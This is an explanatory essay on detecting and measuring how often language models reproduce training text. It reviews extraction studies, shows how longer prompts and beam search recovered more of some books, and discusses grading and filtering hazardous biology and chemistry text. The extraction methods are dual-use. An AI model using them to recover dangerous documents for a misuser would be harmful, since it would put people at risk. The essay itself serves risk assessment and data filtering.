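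The mix of false alarms changes with model size. In the genetics test, 29% of the confident windows from the 6.9-billion-parameter model repeated the prompt, compared with 1.4% of those from the smallest model. A correction that works for one model may therefore do little for another.

Standard phrases also cause false alarms. A model writing about cryptography can predict with high confidence that "Standards and Technology (NIST)" follows "National Institute of". The phrase is in a great many documents, so finding it in one of them doesn't show where the rest of the answer came from. Grammar can also cause false alarms over a few words. "The more she practised, the" has few plausible continuations, and a reader who has never seen the sentence can guess "better".

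The phrase "alcohol, sugar, water, and" is harder to dismiss because it had fewer than five matches and so went into the "memorization" group. But three ingredients can appear in six orders, and a writer can add others or leave out a comma, so each exact version may be rare even though the ingredients often occur together. A model that has learned what goes into a drink could write this list without having seen any of the matching documents. The low count shows that the wording is rare, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is rare or that the model copied the phrase.

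### Copied text that the method misses

The method can also miss real copying, because Pythia's tokenizer differs from the index's and the mismatch hides some exact matches. A researcher could easily estimate how many by cutting the prompts into six-token windows and searching for them. Because the prompts came from The Pile, any window the search didn't find would be a known miss.

Exact search also misses any paraphrase, such as "leave the dough somewhere warm for an hour" in place of "let it rise for sixty minutes in a warm place".

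The 0.9 threshold can also miss a stored passage in a less obvious way. For example, a model might be almost certain of every token in a 50-token passage except every sixth one, to which it gives a probability of 0.8 because a synonym would also fit. Only five confident tokens occur in a row, so no six-token window meets the threshold. Yet under plain sampling, the model would reproduce the whole passage word for word in about one attempt in six, because only eight tokens are uncertain and 0.8⁸ is about 0.17.

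Partial memorisation does show in token probabilities. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tracked model uncertainty token by token across 10,000 sentences. Uncertainty fell at around the 32nd token, where the memorised part began, in both fully and half-memorised sentences. Looking for this drop might catch passages whose token probabilities never stay above a fixed threshold for long enough. Uncertainty was also lower in larger models, so a fixed threshold doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

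### Facts learned without their wording

A model can also learn what a document says without being able to recite it. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses invented material to study the difference. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, make up 100 events and expand each into a structured fact sheet. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions about the 1,500 documents, such as where the first test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place (Lake Ypsilon). After the researchers removed duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, 3,036 questions remained.

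They then trained several Llama and Gemma models further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, leaving out the questions. With enough repetition, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of the training documents exactly, but they almost never did so for held-back documents. The held-back documents did become easier to predict, slightly more so when they described events that also appeared in the training documents. This suggests that some of the content carried over to wording the models had never seen.

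The results on multiple-choice questions are less clear. Before even the strongest models could complete all the documents, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events in its training documents. It improved nearly as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on questions about events it had never read about. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the particular facts, such as learning what names and answers look like in this kind of document. The questions also had flaws, such as a stock wrong answer, "Western and Eastern", that appeared in nearly a third of them.

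The results for the fact sheets show more clearly that better copying does not always mean more usable knowledge. Models trained only on the sheets memorised them almost at once but improved the least at answering questions, while models trained on the varied documents improved more. The set of sheets was much smaller, so the models saw each one more often, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not separate the effect of repetition from that of style. Still, an investigator should not assume that a model can use a passage it recites, or that it lacks the facts if it produces no confident copy.

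### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even perfect reproduction can have different causes. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* studied passages for which Pythia, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. It divides them into three groups:

- **Recitation** is the reproduction of text with at least six copies in the corpus, such as a software licence or a well-known prayer.
- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a repeating or counting pattern, such as a numbered list of chapters. A model can do this even if the exact text was never in its training data.
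- **Recollection** is the reproduction of any other text, which has few copies and no such pattern.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorised passages at every model size. Recollection grew the fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Its share also rose through most of training, and repeated exposure to common text cannot explain that rise.

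If a model reproduced a rare hazardous document, the output might be recollection. If many websites had copied the document, the output might be recitation instead, and perplexity would be a poor guide to whether the model had memorised the document. Standard headings or numbered steps might be reconstruction, which would show only that the model had learned the format.

Some features of technical documents could make recollection more likely, and others could make it less likely. Rare text was less likely to be memorised if it contained rare tokens, which are common in specialised vocabulary. However, an unusual opening made memorisation more likely, probably because only one continuation ever followed it in training. The examples of recollected prose were largely legal and religious texts, which often differ only slightly from other texts in the corpus, so the growth in recollection may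 not apply to a technical paper with no similar texts in the corpus.

### Is predictable text easier to memorise?

Several recent studies describe the link between confidence and memorisation in terms of entropy, the average uncertainty about what comes next. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while an outcome known in advance has none. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the Entropy-Memorization Law, a 2025 finding that the memorisation score changes linearly with the entropy of the text and that low-entropy text is easier to memorise. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that memorisation is less likely when many different continuations follow the same opening. For example, so many stories continue from "Once upon a time there was a" that a model is unlikely to link the phrase to any one of them.

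An experiment with random strings of letters suggests the opposite. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) divides training into an early phase, in which the model predicts letters from their frequencies, and a later phase, in which it memorises the string. The model predicted low-entropy strings more accurately in the early phase but then memorised them more slowly.

These findings can be reconciled if the usual memorisation scores count correct guesses as memorisation. A model guesses many tokens correctly in predictable text without storing much of it, so the text looks well memorised. This explanation is tentative because random letters are very different from prose, but it fits the other evidence that predictability inflates apparent copying.

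Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Frequency* that memorisation scores fell sharply as perplexity rose in about 10,000 sequences from The Pile. But about 79% of the memorised sequences had low redundancy, meaning that their tokens were hard to predict from one another. The researchers nevertheless conclude that more redundant content is more memorable. The 79% figure is difficult to interpret without knowing what share of the sequences that were not memorised also had low redundancy.

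### Correcting for predictability

Comparing the model's confidence with how predictable the text is in general would give a better signal than raw perplexity. One way to estimate that predictability is to use a reference model that has not seen the passage. If both models are confident, the text is probably just easy to predict, but if only the model under investigation is confident, its training data is a more likely explanation.

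Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested this with a randomised experiment. They generated artificial sequences, inserted them into randomly chosen public-domain books, and included the books in the 3 trillion tokens used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They kept a similar set of sequences out of the training data. Because they chose at random which sequences to include, comparing the two sets can show the effect of training itself.

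The researchers then tried to tell the two sets of 100-token sequences apart. One method used the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Another divided that loss by the loss of a reference model, Llama 2 7B, on the same text. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random sequence from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5.

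| Insertions in the book | Raw loss | Loss relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.529 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.611 | 0.748 |

The correction helped, especially for text with many repetitions. But a rare hazardous document is closest to the first row, where raw loss was no better than guessing and the corrected signal was only slightly better. Larger models memorise more, so the same test might work better on them.

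At 1,000 insertions, the corrected signal worked best on sequences with high perplexity under the reference model. Its AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Meeus and colleagues also found that naturally repeated passages in The Pile tend to have lower perplexity the more often they occur. Studies of natural text can therefore confound the effects of repetition and predictability.

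A reference model trained on much of the same web text may have memorised the same document, and the correction would then hide a real copy. File compression avoids this problem because it requires no training data. A compression program shortens repetitive text, so a low-perplexity passage is more suspicious if it compresses poorly. This method is good for removing loops but less useful for ordinary grammar and common knowledge, because a standard compression program has no information about either.

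Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid a second model altogether. They ask whether a continuation s is likely only after its own opening p, or after other openings too. A sequence counts as memorised if it passes two thresholds, m and n:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model produces s after the opening p. P(s) is the average probability of s after many openings drawn at random from the training data. Suppose a model gives "All rights reserved" a probability of 0.6 after one web page and 0.03 on average. The ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) is 20. If it gives "the hedgehog won by a whisker" a probability of 0.6 after one opening and one in a million on average, the ratio is 600,000, which is much better evidence of a link to a particular source.

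Tiwari and colleagues found that 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would classify as memorised failed this test with the largest Llama and OPT models they tested. About 40% failed even in a collection where every sequence occurs only once in the training data. The rarity of an exact sequence is therefore not enough to show that a model memorised it, as the list of drink ingredients also suggests.

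In a test with 50 passages and a small GPT-2 model, the measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a given passage. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and every continuation was a name.

Random openings may also be too weak a comparison for technical text. "Knead the dough for ten minutes" is unlikely after a random web page, but it could follow the opening of almost any bread recipe. A high ratio might then reflect the subject rather than a particular document, so an investigator should also try openings from other documents on the same subject. Tiwari and colleagues also designed the test to audit known pairs of openings and continuations in the training data, so anyone checking a suspicious passage would first have to find a candidate source.

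## Measuring how often a model reproduces its training text

The measured rate at which a model reproduces its training text depends on what counts as a copy, which prompts are used and how many attempts are allowed. For OLMo 3, the share of outputs containing a long copied passage ranges from 0.8% to 41.4% when only the prompt changes.

### Four measures and one recipe

Suppose a training document contains a short introduction to a flatbread recipe, followed by this sentence: "Mix 500 grams of flour with 300 grams of water, add 5 grams of salt and knead for ten minutes." A researcher prompts a model with the introduction, and the model reproduces the sentence, except that it writes 50 grams of salt instead of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, each word or number counts as one token, so the sentence has 20 tokens.

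The strictest measure is exact continuation, also called prefix extraction. The researcher gives the model the opening of a training document and has it choose the most probable token at every step. The attempt succeeds only if the next stretch, usually 50 tokens, matches the original exactly. Any mismatch counts as a failure, so the flatbread output fails, just as it would have if the model had written "then knead" or something unrelated to flatbread.

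Probabilistic extraction replaces this yes-or-no result with the probability that the model, choosing its tokens at random in the usual way, produces the exact text. The researcher doesn't have to generate anything. They run the model on the true text, read off the probability of each token after the true text before it, and multiply:

P(passage | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.3, "50" a probability of 0.6 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.99, the correct recipe has a probability of 0.3 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 25%. Prefix extraction would record a failure, even though the model would write the correct recipe in about a quarter of attempts. The version with too much salt is twice as likely, but the 25% figure doesn't show this.

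A more lenient measure is the longest shared span, the longest unbroken stretch of text that occurs in both the output and the corpus. In the example it is 11 words, from "Mix" to "add". It suits searching a whole corpus, because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which document the model might copy. However, the score depends on where an error falls. If the model had got the salt right but written "ten hours" at the end, the span would be 19 words, even though the error would still ruin the bread.

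Near-verbatim recall is the most lenient of the four. A program finds the blocks of words that the output and a reference text share in the same order, joins blocks with only a small gap between them and discards the short ones. Then:

near-verbatim recall = matched words ÷ words in the reference text

The flatbread output scores 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. The measure comes from *Extracting books from production language models*, the 2026 study of commercial models, and it suits novels better than instructions.

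| Measure | Result for the recipe | Does it detect the wrong quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact continuation | Failure | Yes, but any other change gives the same result |
| Probability of the correct text | 25% per attempt | Only if the researcher also scores the wrong version |
| Longest shared span | 11 of 20 words | The span ends there, as it would at a harmless change |
| Near-verbatim recall | 95% | Hardly |

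None of these scores separates a serious error from a trivial one.

### Repeated attempts

A model that samples its tokens gives different answers to the same prompt, so a passage that is missing from one answer may appear in the next. If it has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the passage appears at least once about 63% of the time. This is below 100%, even though the passage appears once per thousand attempts on average, because some batches of a thousand contain it two or three times and others don't contain it at all.

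| Attempts at p = 0.001 | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The probability of an exact copy falls quickly with length. A model that gives every token a probability of 90%, the minimum for a low-perplexity span, reproduces a 50-token passage in about 0.5% of attempts and a 100-token passage in about 0.003%. To have a 0.1% chance of being reproduced, a 50-token passage needs an average token probability of 87%, and a 500-token passage needs 98.6%. A model may therefore reproduce many short extracts from a document but still be very unlikely to reproduce all of it without a mistake.

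### Two hundred books and fourteen models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied probabilistic extraction to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that developers used to train several of these models. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

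The researchers took a 100-token stretch of each book, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability of the next 50. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation, which gave about 27,000 overlapping stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. A stretch counted as extracted if the probability of its last 50 tokens was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.15 or less. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

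To check that the threshold excluded chance matches, the researchers ran the same test on text that the models could not have memorised. One control used Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Another used Llama models and books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In both cases, almost nothing passed except copyright notices and famous quotations, which probably appeared elsewhere in the training data.

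Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random stretches from across Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The table gives coverage for two novels at three levels of probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
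| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how much of a book they reproduce. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Longer prompts recovered more text from some books. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

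A model that memorises little on average may therefore still have memorised a particular hazardous document, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another. The heavily memorised books were often very popular, so a technical document with few copies has probably been memorised much less than *Harry Potter*, as *Sandman Slim* was.

Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires having about half of it already, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover *Harry Potter* in one run, starting from a few words of its first line. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and keeps the best. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting, but the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph, which in a set of instructions might contain a necessary step.

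### Memorised text that is out of reach

The books study set its threshold of 0.1% cautiously high. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, some of the same researchers work out how low a threshold can go before ordinary predictability explains the result. Cooper and colleagues score a set of N control passages, which resemble the candidate passage but were not in the training data, and then compute

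p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

With 999 controls and an accepted false-positive rate of 1%, the candidate has to score higher than the tenth-best control. The test also rules out repetition that isn't evidence of memorization. A model that follows an instruction to repeat a sentence will repeat unseen text as readily as training text, so the controls score as high as the candidates and none of the candidates passes. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the controls are similar to the candidates and the model hasn't seen them.

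The researchers had to adapt this approach for single books. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations from older works and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

Nobody could extract most of that text by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, sampling would recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with controls and appears within a realistic number of attempts.

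Allowing up to five changed, added or missing tokens in each 50-token passage raises the share from 12.3% to 18.7%. The 18.7% is a lower bound because each passage has too many near-copies to score them all. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore searches for the most probable ones. According to Cooper and colleagues, the search can also extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples, so a calculation based on simple sampling can overstate how hard extraction is.

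A measure that counts near-copies can again include text with serious errors. If one wrong token is acceptable in the flatbread recipe, the probability of reproduction rises from 25% to at least 74%, but two-thirds of that 74% comes from the version with ten times too much salt.

### Reproduction without a training document in the prompt

The books study measures what a model reproduces when the prompt contains part of the book. Barmina and colleagues compare this kind of test with less helpful prompts, in a framework they call PropMe. They tested three models:

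- Comma has 7 billion parameters and learned from Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
- DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish collection called Dynaword and the rest from Common Pile.
- OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and learned from Dolma 3, a much larger corpus drawn mostly from the web.

The researchers checked DFM Decoder against both of its collections, for a total of four pairings of model and corpus. They tested each pairing in five settings. In four of these, they did not try to extract anything and gave the model either no prompt, one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence written by a volunteer, or a sentence from an unseen source that resembled its training data. In the fifth, they gave it the first 50 tokens of a training document.

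The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in full in the relevant corpus. For Dolma 3, this excluded 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences, which shows how much ordinary language a large corpus contains word for word. Each setting produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. In the settings that used sentences or document openings as prompts, these were ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. They then used SimpleTrace to search the full corpus for every output.

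The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus, excluding endless loops.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar unseen source | Document opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
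| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Natural sentences led to far less copying than document openings did. The difference was also large for complete copies, meaning outputs of at least 50 tokens that occurred in full in a training document. With either kind of sentence, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% with document openings.

To compare the settings, the researchers define a propensity score:

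propensity = f(ordinary) ÷ (f(ordinary) + f(extraction))

Here f is any measure of reproduction between 0 and 1, taken once with a prompt that isn't designed to extract anything and once with document openings. A propensity of 0.5 means the model reproduces equally in both settings. For example, Comma's near-verbatim recall was 0.0023 with everyday sentences and 0.0291 with document openings, so its propensity is 0.0023 ÷ (0.0023 + 0.0291), or about 0.07. PropMe's version of recall divides by the length of the output instead of the reference, so a copied sentence can score 100% even if it comes from a long book.

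For natural sentences, the scores based on this recall ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. With no prompt, the scores were 0.55 for Comma, 0.51 for DFM Decoder on Dynaword and 0.74 for OLMo 3, though only OLMo 3's was clearly above 0.5. DFM Decoder scored lower on Common Pile because its unprompted text was mostly in Danish.

The score is relative, so it doesn't measure how much a model copies. A model that copies in 2 outputs per thousand without extraction and 4 with it has a propensity of 0.33, and so does a model that copies in 200 and 400. Barmina and colleagues therefore report the underlying rates next to each score.

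The researchers inspected 100 matched outputs per setting. Without a prompt, Comma's duplicated boilerplate was mainly software licences and code, OLMo 3's was mainly coding exercises and code, and DFM Decoder's on Dynaword was mainly formulaic notices from old newspapers. Comma also reproduced passages whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the corpus, so duplication doesn't explain all the matches. These passages appeared in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% of outputs prompted with document openings.

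Recovering a chosen document is much harder than producing a long match to any training document. When prompted with a document's opening, the models wrote that document's actual next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, and most long matches came from other documents. For Comma, the rate was 0.9% when the passage occurred once in the corpus and 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 prompts. The 0.9% rate is more relevant to a rare technical document.

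These results also show that researchers need to estimate the probability of a match separately for each passage, rather than put an average rate into the formula for repeated attempts. Comma produced a long match in 13.6% of its outputs for document openings. If every opening had that same chance, about 77% of them would lead to at least one match in ten attempts. The actual figure was 35.9%, because some openings lead to a match nearly every time and many never do.

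All three are base models, which continue text and have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce its training text. They also did not test prompts that name a document's topic or author without quoting it, which are closer to what a user might type.

### Ordinary requests to chat models

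In 2024, Aerni and colleagues measured how often chat models reproduce text from the web in ordinary use, though the models they tested are now old. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks. When part of a model's output matched text on the web, they did not count any of it that also appeared in the prompt.

The average overlap with strings of at least 50 characters ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Nearly 73,000 real conversations with older models gave similar rates. Requests for encyclopedia entries had the highest overlap, at more than 27%. These percentages can't be compared with PropMe's, because 50 characters is only about 12 to 17 tokens and many strings that short are common phrases.

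Two comparisons help separate copying from common phrasing. The first compares the models' answers with human answers to similar tasks, posted online after the models' training data ended. The median human answer had no overlap, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%. Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7% because a few reviewers had plagiarised. The second comparison uses news articles that the models wrote about real events. Overlap was nearly twice as high for events before the end of the training data as for later ones, which suggests that memorisation contributed.

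The researchers also tried prompts that encouraged creativity. These reduced the average overlap considerably, but some answers still contained very long copied passages.

### Medical text

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on biomedical text. The researchers studied general models that developers had trained further on medical documents, including Meditron, which is based on Llama 2. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from a document and checked whether the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original text.

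| Source of the text | Llama 2 7B | Meditron 7B | Meditron 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% | 21.78% |
| Abstracts from MEDLINE, a biomedical database | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.59% |
| Full articles from PubMed Central, an open archive | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.41% |

The further training increased copying from clinical guidelines more than eightfold but made little difference for research papers. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 may already have seen the MEDLINE abstracts. A manual review included 400 matches from the guidelines, of which 192 were identical disclaimers. Across all the sources, the review found 118 matches that contained information about drugs, such as instructions and side effects.

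Technical accounts of biological or chemical hazards probably resemble research articles more than guidelines with a standard disclaimer, so the low rates for articles are mildly reassuring. But these rates are averages, and the books study shows that a low average can include some texts with much higher rates. The study also did not test hazardous text.

Copying tended to stop early in the output. Most of Meditron 7B's 10.48% rate came from the first 100 tokens, so a long procedure would be harder to obtain in full than the overall rate suggests.

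Measuring only long matches can miss short details that matter, such as the most important quantity in a set of instructions. Li and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice medical questions, then removed an answer option, which may be only a few words long, and asked the models to fill it in. On one set of questions, Med-Llama-3 supplied the exact missing option in 15% of cases, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 model. On the 30-token measure, the two models were much closer, at 4.2% and 3.1%.

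Memorised text also tends to survive further training. After the researchers trained Meditron 7B on a new medical task, it still reproduced about 93% of the guideline passages that the original version had reproduced from 500-token prompts, and about 79% with 50-token prompts. Of the passages that either version reproduced from 500-token prompts, 87% were common to both. PropMe's results for DFM Decoder were similar. Further training, mostly on Danish, reduced long matches with the English corpus only from 13.6% to 11.4%. A developer should not expect unrelated training to remove a memorised document.

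### Measures for accidental readers and misusers

The relevant measures for readers who come across training text by accident are the longest shared span and the overlap rate, averaged over outputs from ordinary prompts. Even a low rate can affect many people. Aerni and colleagues found matches of 1,000 characters in about 0.01% of answers. At that rate, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would produce about 1,000 answers with such matches daily. Estimating accidental exposure to hazardous text also requires knowing what share of these matches is hazardous, which none of these studies measured.

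A misuser can choose the prompt and try again, so the risk depends on the probability of reproducing a particular document within a realistic number of attempts. An average over random documents is of little use for assessing this. Near-verbatim measures are also relevant, since a misuser may not mind a few changed words. Successful prefix extraction is good evidence that a model has memorised a document, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the document can't be extracted, as the effect of longer prompts on extracting *Beloved* demonstrates.

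Someone misusing the model also has to recognise the right answer. In a thousand attempts at the flatbread recipe, the model would write the correct 5 grams of salt about 250 times and 50 grams about 500 times. A baker would spot the mistake, but a beginner who trusted the most frequent answer would choose the wrong amount, and more attempts would make them more confident in it.

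## Judging whether reproduced text is dangerous

Tracing can identify the document a passage came from, and measures of reproduction can show how much of that document a model repeats, but neither shows whether the text would help anyone cause harm. A model can recite a laboratory safety notice word for word or explain a dangerous method in wording that does not appear in its training corpus.

### Grading a passage

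A reviewer could grade a passage by asking five questions:

1. Relevance: does it concern making or using a weapon, or only a subject that weapons research shares with medicine and industry?
2. Specificity: does it give details that someone could act on, or only general statements?
3. Completeness: how much of what the reader needs does it contain?
4. Correctness: would it work as written?
5. Availability: how easily could the reader have found the same information elsewhere?

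Suppose a bakery wants to keep its ginger cake recipe secret, but a copy has ended up in a model's training corpus. A reviewer looks at three outputs. One contains the six-token window "overnight in a cool dark cupboard", which occurs only in the recipe. Another repeats word for word the recipe's 120-word introduction about how the founder's grandmother invented the cake. The last explains the whole method in new wording and matches nothing in the corpus.

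| Criterion | Six-token window | Copied introduction | Method in new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Unclear | About the cake, but not how to bake it | High |
| Specificity | Low | Low | High |
| Completeness | Almost nothing | None of the method | Every step |
| Correctness | Nothing to check | Correct | Unknown until a baker checks it |
| Available elsewhere | Makes no difference | On the bakery's website | No |

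An investigator who has the training corpus can use a six-token window to find the hazardous document it matches, but a person who reads only the window learns nothing about how to carry out the procedure in that document. This will be true of nearly every window, because six tokens are usually just four or five words.

The bakery should worry only about output that gives the method in new wording, which a search for exact matches would miss. Such output could also be more useful than a quotation, because a model can leave out the passage about the grandmother, adapt the quantities to the reader's cake tin and answer questions about a step that went wrong.

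Adding the five grades together would be misleading, because perfect instructions for something unrelated to the hazard would get a high total. It makes more sense to treat relevance as a condition and report the other four grades separately. The reviewer should also state how much expertise they assume the reader has, since an expert can supply a missing temperature that a beginner may not notice is missing. Several outputs can also fill gaps in one another, so the reviewer should grade the whole set as well as each passage.

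Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, use a simpler scale with three levels of relevance: general science (such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell), expert knowledge closely related to weapons, and instructions for the weapons themselves. When they collected text on computer security, they also had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept only those rated 9 or 10. A passage got a high rating only if it contained enough technical detail for someone to carry out an attack, so a textbook on the same subject would usually not qualify. A similar rating for biology and chemistry would help separate documents that mention a hazard from documents that explain how to create one.

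### Experts, keywords and classifiers

Experts are the best judges of relevance and correctness, but they can read only a small amount of text. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question in the WMDP benchmark, and two more judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive. Li and colleagues removed any question that an expert flagged. This rule is sensible for deciding what to publish, but if it were used to measure how much hazardous text a model produces, it would count every doubtful case as dangerous.

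A training corpus is too large for one person to review document by document. The collection used in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contained about 410 million web documents. At one minute per document, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,400 years to read it.

Keyword lists take little enough compute to run on every document. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers related to biological threats. After further checks, they had 6,178 terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

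On a test set of labelled papers, the list flagged 98% of the relevant papers (its recall), and 58% of the papers it flagged were relevant (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when the researchers added web documents, though they had selected some of these because the list had already flagged them. The low precision is unsurprising, since the list's terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

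In both test sets, more than a third of the documents were relevant. On the open web, relevant documents are much rarer, so precision would be far lower. The list flagged 8.4% of the web documents. If 100 in every million documents were relevant and the list found 98 of them, it would flag about 84,000 documents, and only one in about 860 would be relevant.

The relevant papers came from a collection that includes the sources of the WMDP questions. Even a correct label therefore means only that a document covers similar science, not that it would help anyone make a weapon.

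A classifier trained on labelled examples can take the whole text into account. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on 198,184 documents and used it to check documents that the keyword list had flagged. They were concerned that a classifier trained on academic papers would miss the same information in another form, so they added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. This precaution would matter when checking a model's outputs, which seldom look like academic papers. The classifier splits long documents into pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold, so it can catch a short relevant passage in a long text, but a six-token window would give it almost no context.

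A good test result may also not carry over to real documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that adding the method that scored best on artificial documents made a filter for real training data worse.

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical about labelling, but it concerns models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, rather than on text. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent risky predictions while preserving useful ones. This applies less directly to text, since an expert can recognise written instructions. But even if every document is labelled, a model could still combine harmless documents into harmful advice.

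### Comparing the perplexity of two models

Comparing a document's perplexity under two models can help identify its subject. In one version of this method, which Chen and colleagues call holdout loss, a general model and a model specialised on hazardous material each compute the document's perplexity. The method flags the document if its perplexity is much lower under the specialised model. They made the specialised model in two ways, by training a general model further on harmful documents and by putting such documents in its prompt.

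One way to express the comparison is as a ratio:

ratio = perplexity under the general model ÷ perplexity under the specialised model

Suppose the aim is to find documents about beekeeping, using one general model and one trained further on beekeeping manuals. The perplexities might look like this:

| Document | General model | Beekeeping model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New beekeeping manual | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
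| Nursery rhyme | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| Tax guide | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 2, the method flags only the manual, even though the manual has the highest perplexity of the three under the general model. The nursery rhyme has extremely low perplexity under both models, so comparing them gives no reason to connect the rhyme with bees.

The comparison differs from selecting passages by the generating model's confidence. A model can assign a probability close to 1 to the next word in a nursery rhyme, a software licence or a chemistry paper, so the probability alone doesn't show which of these it is writing. The comparison can also detect a relevant passage that the generating model wrote with low confidence, or one that a person wrote.

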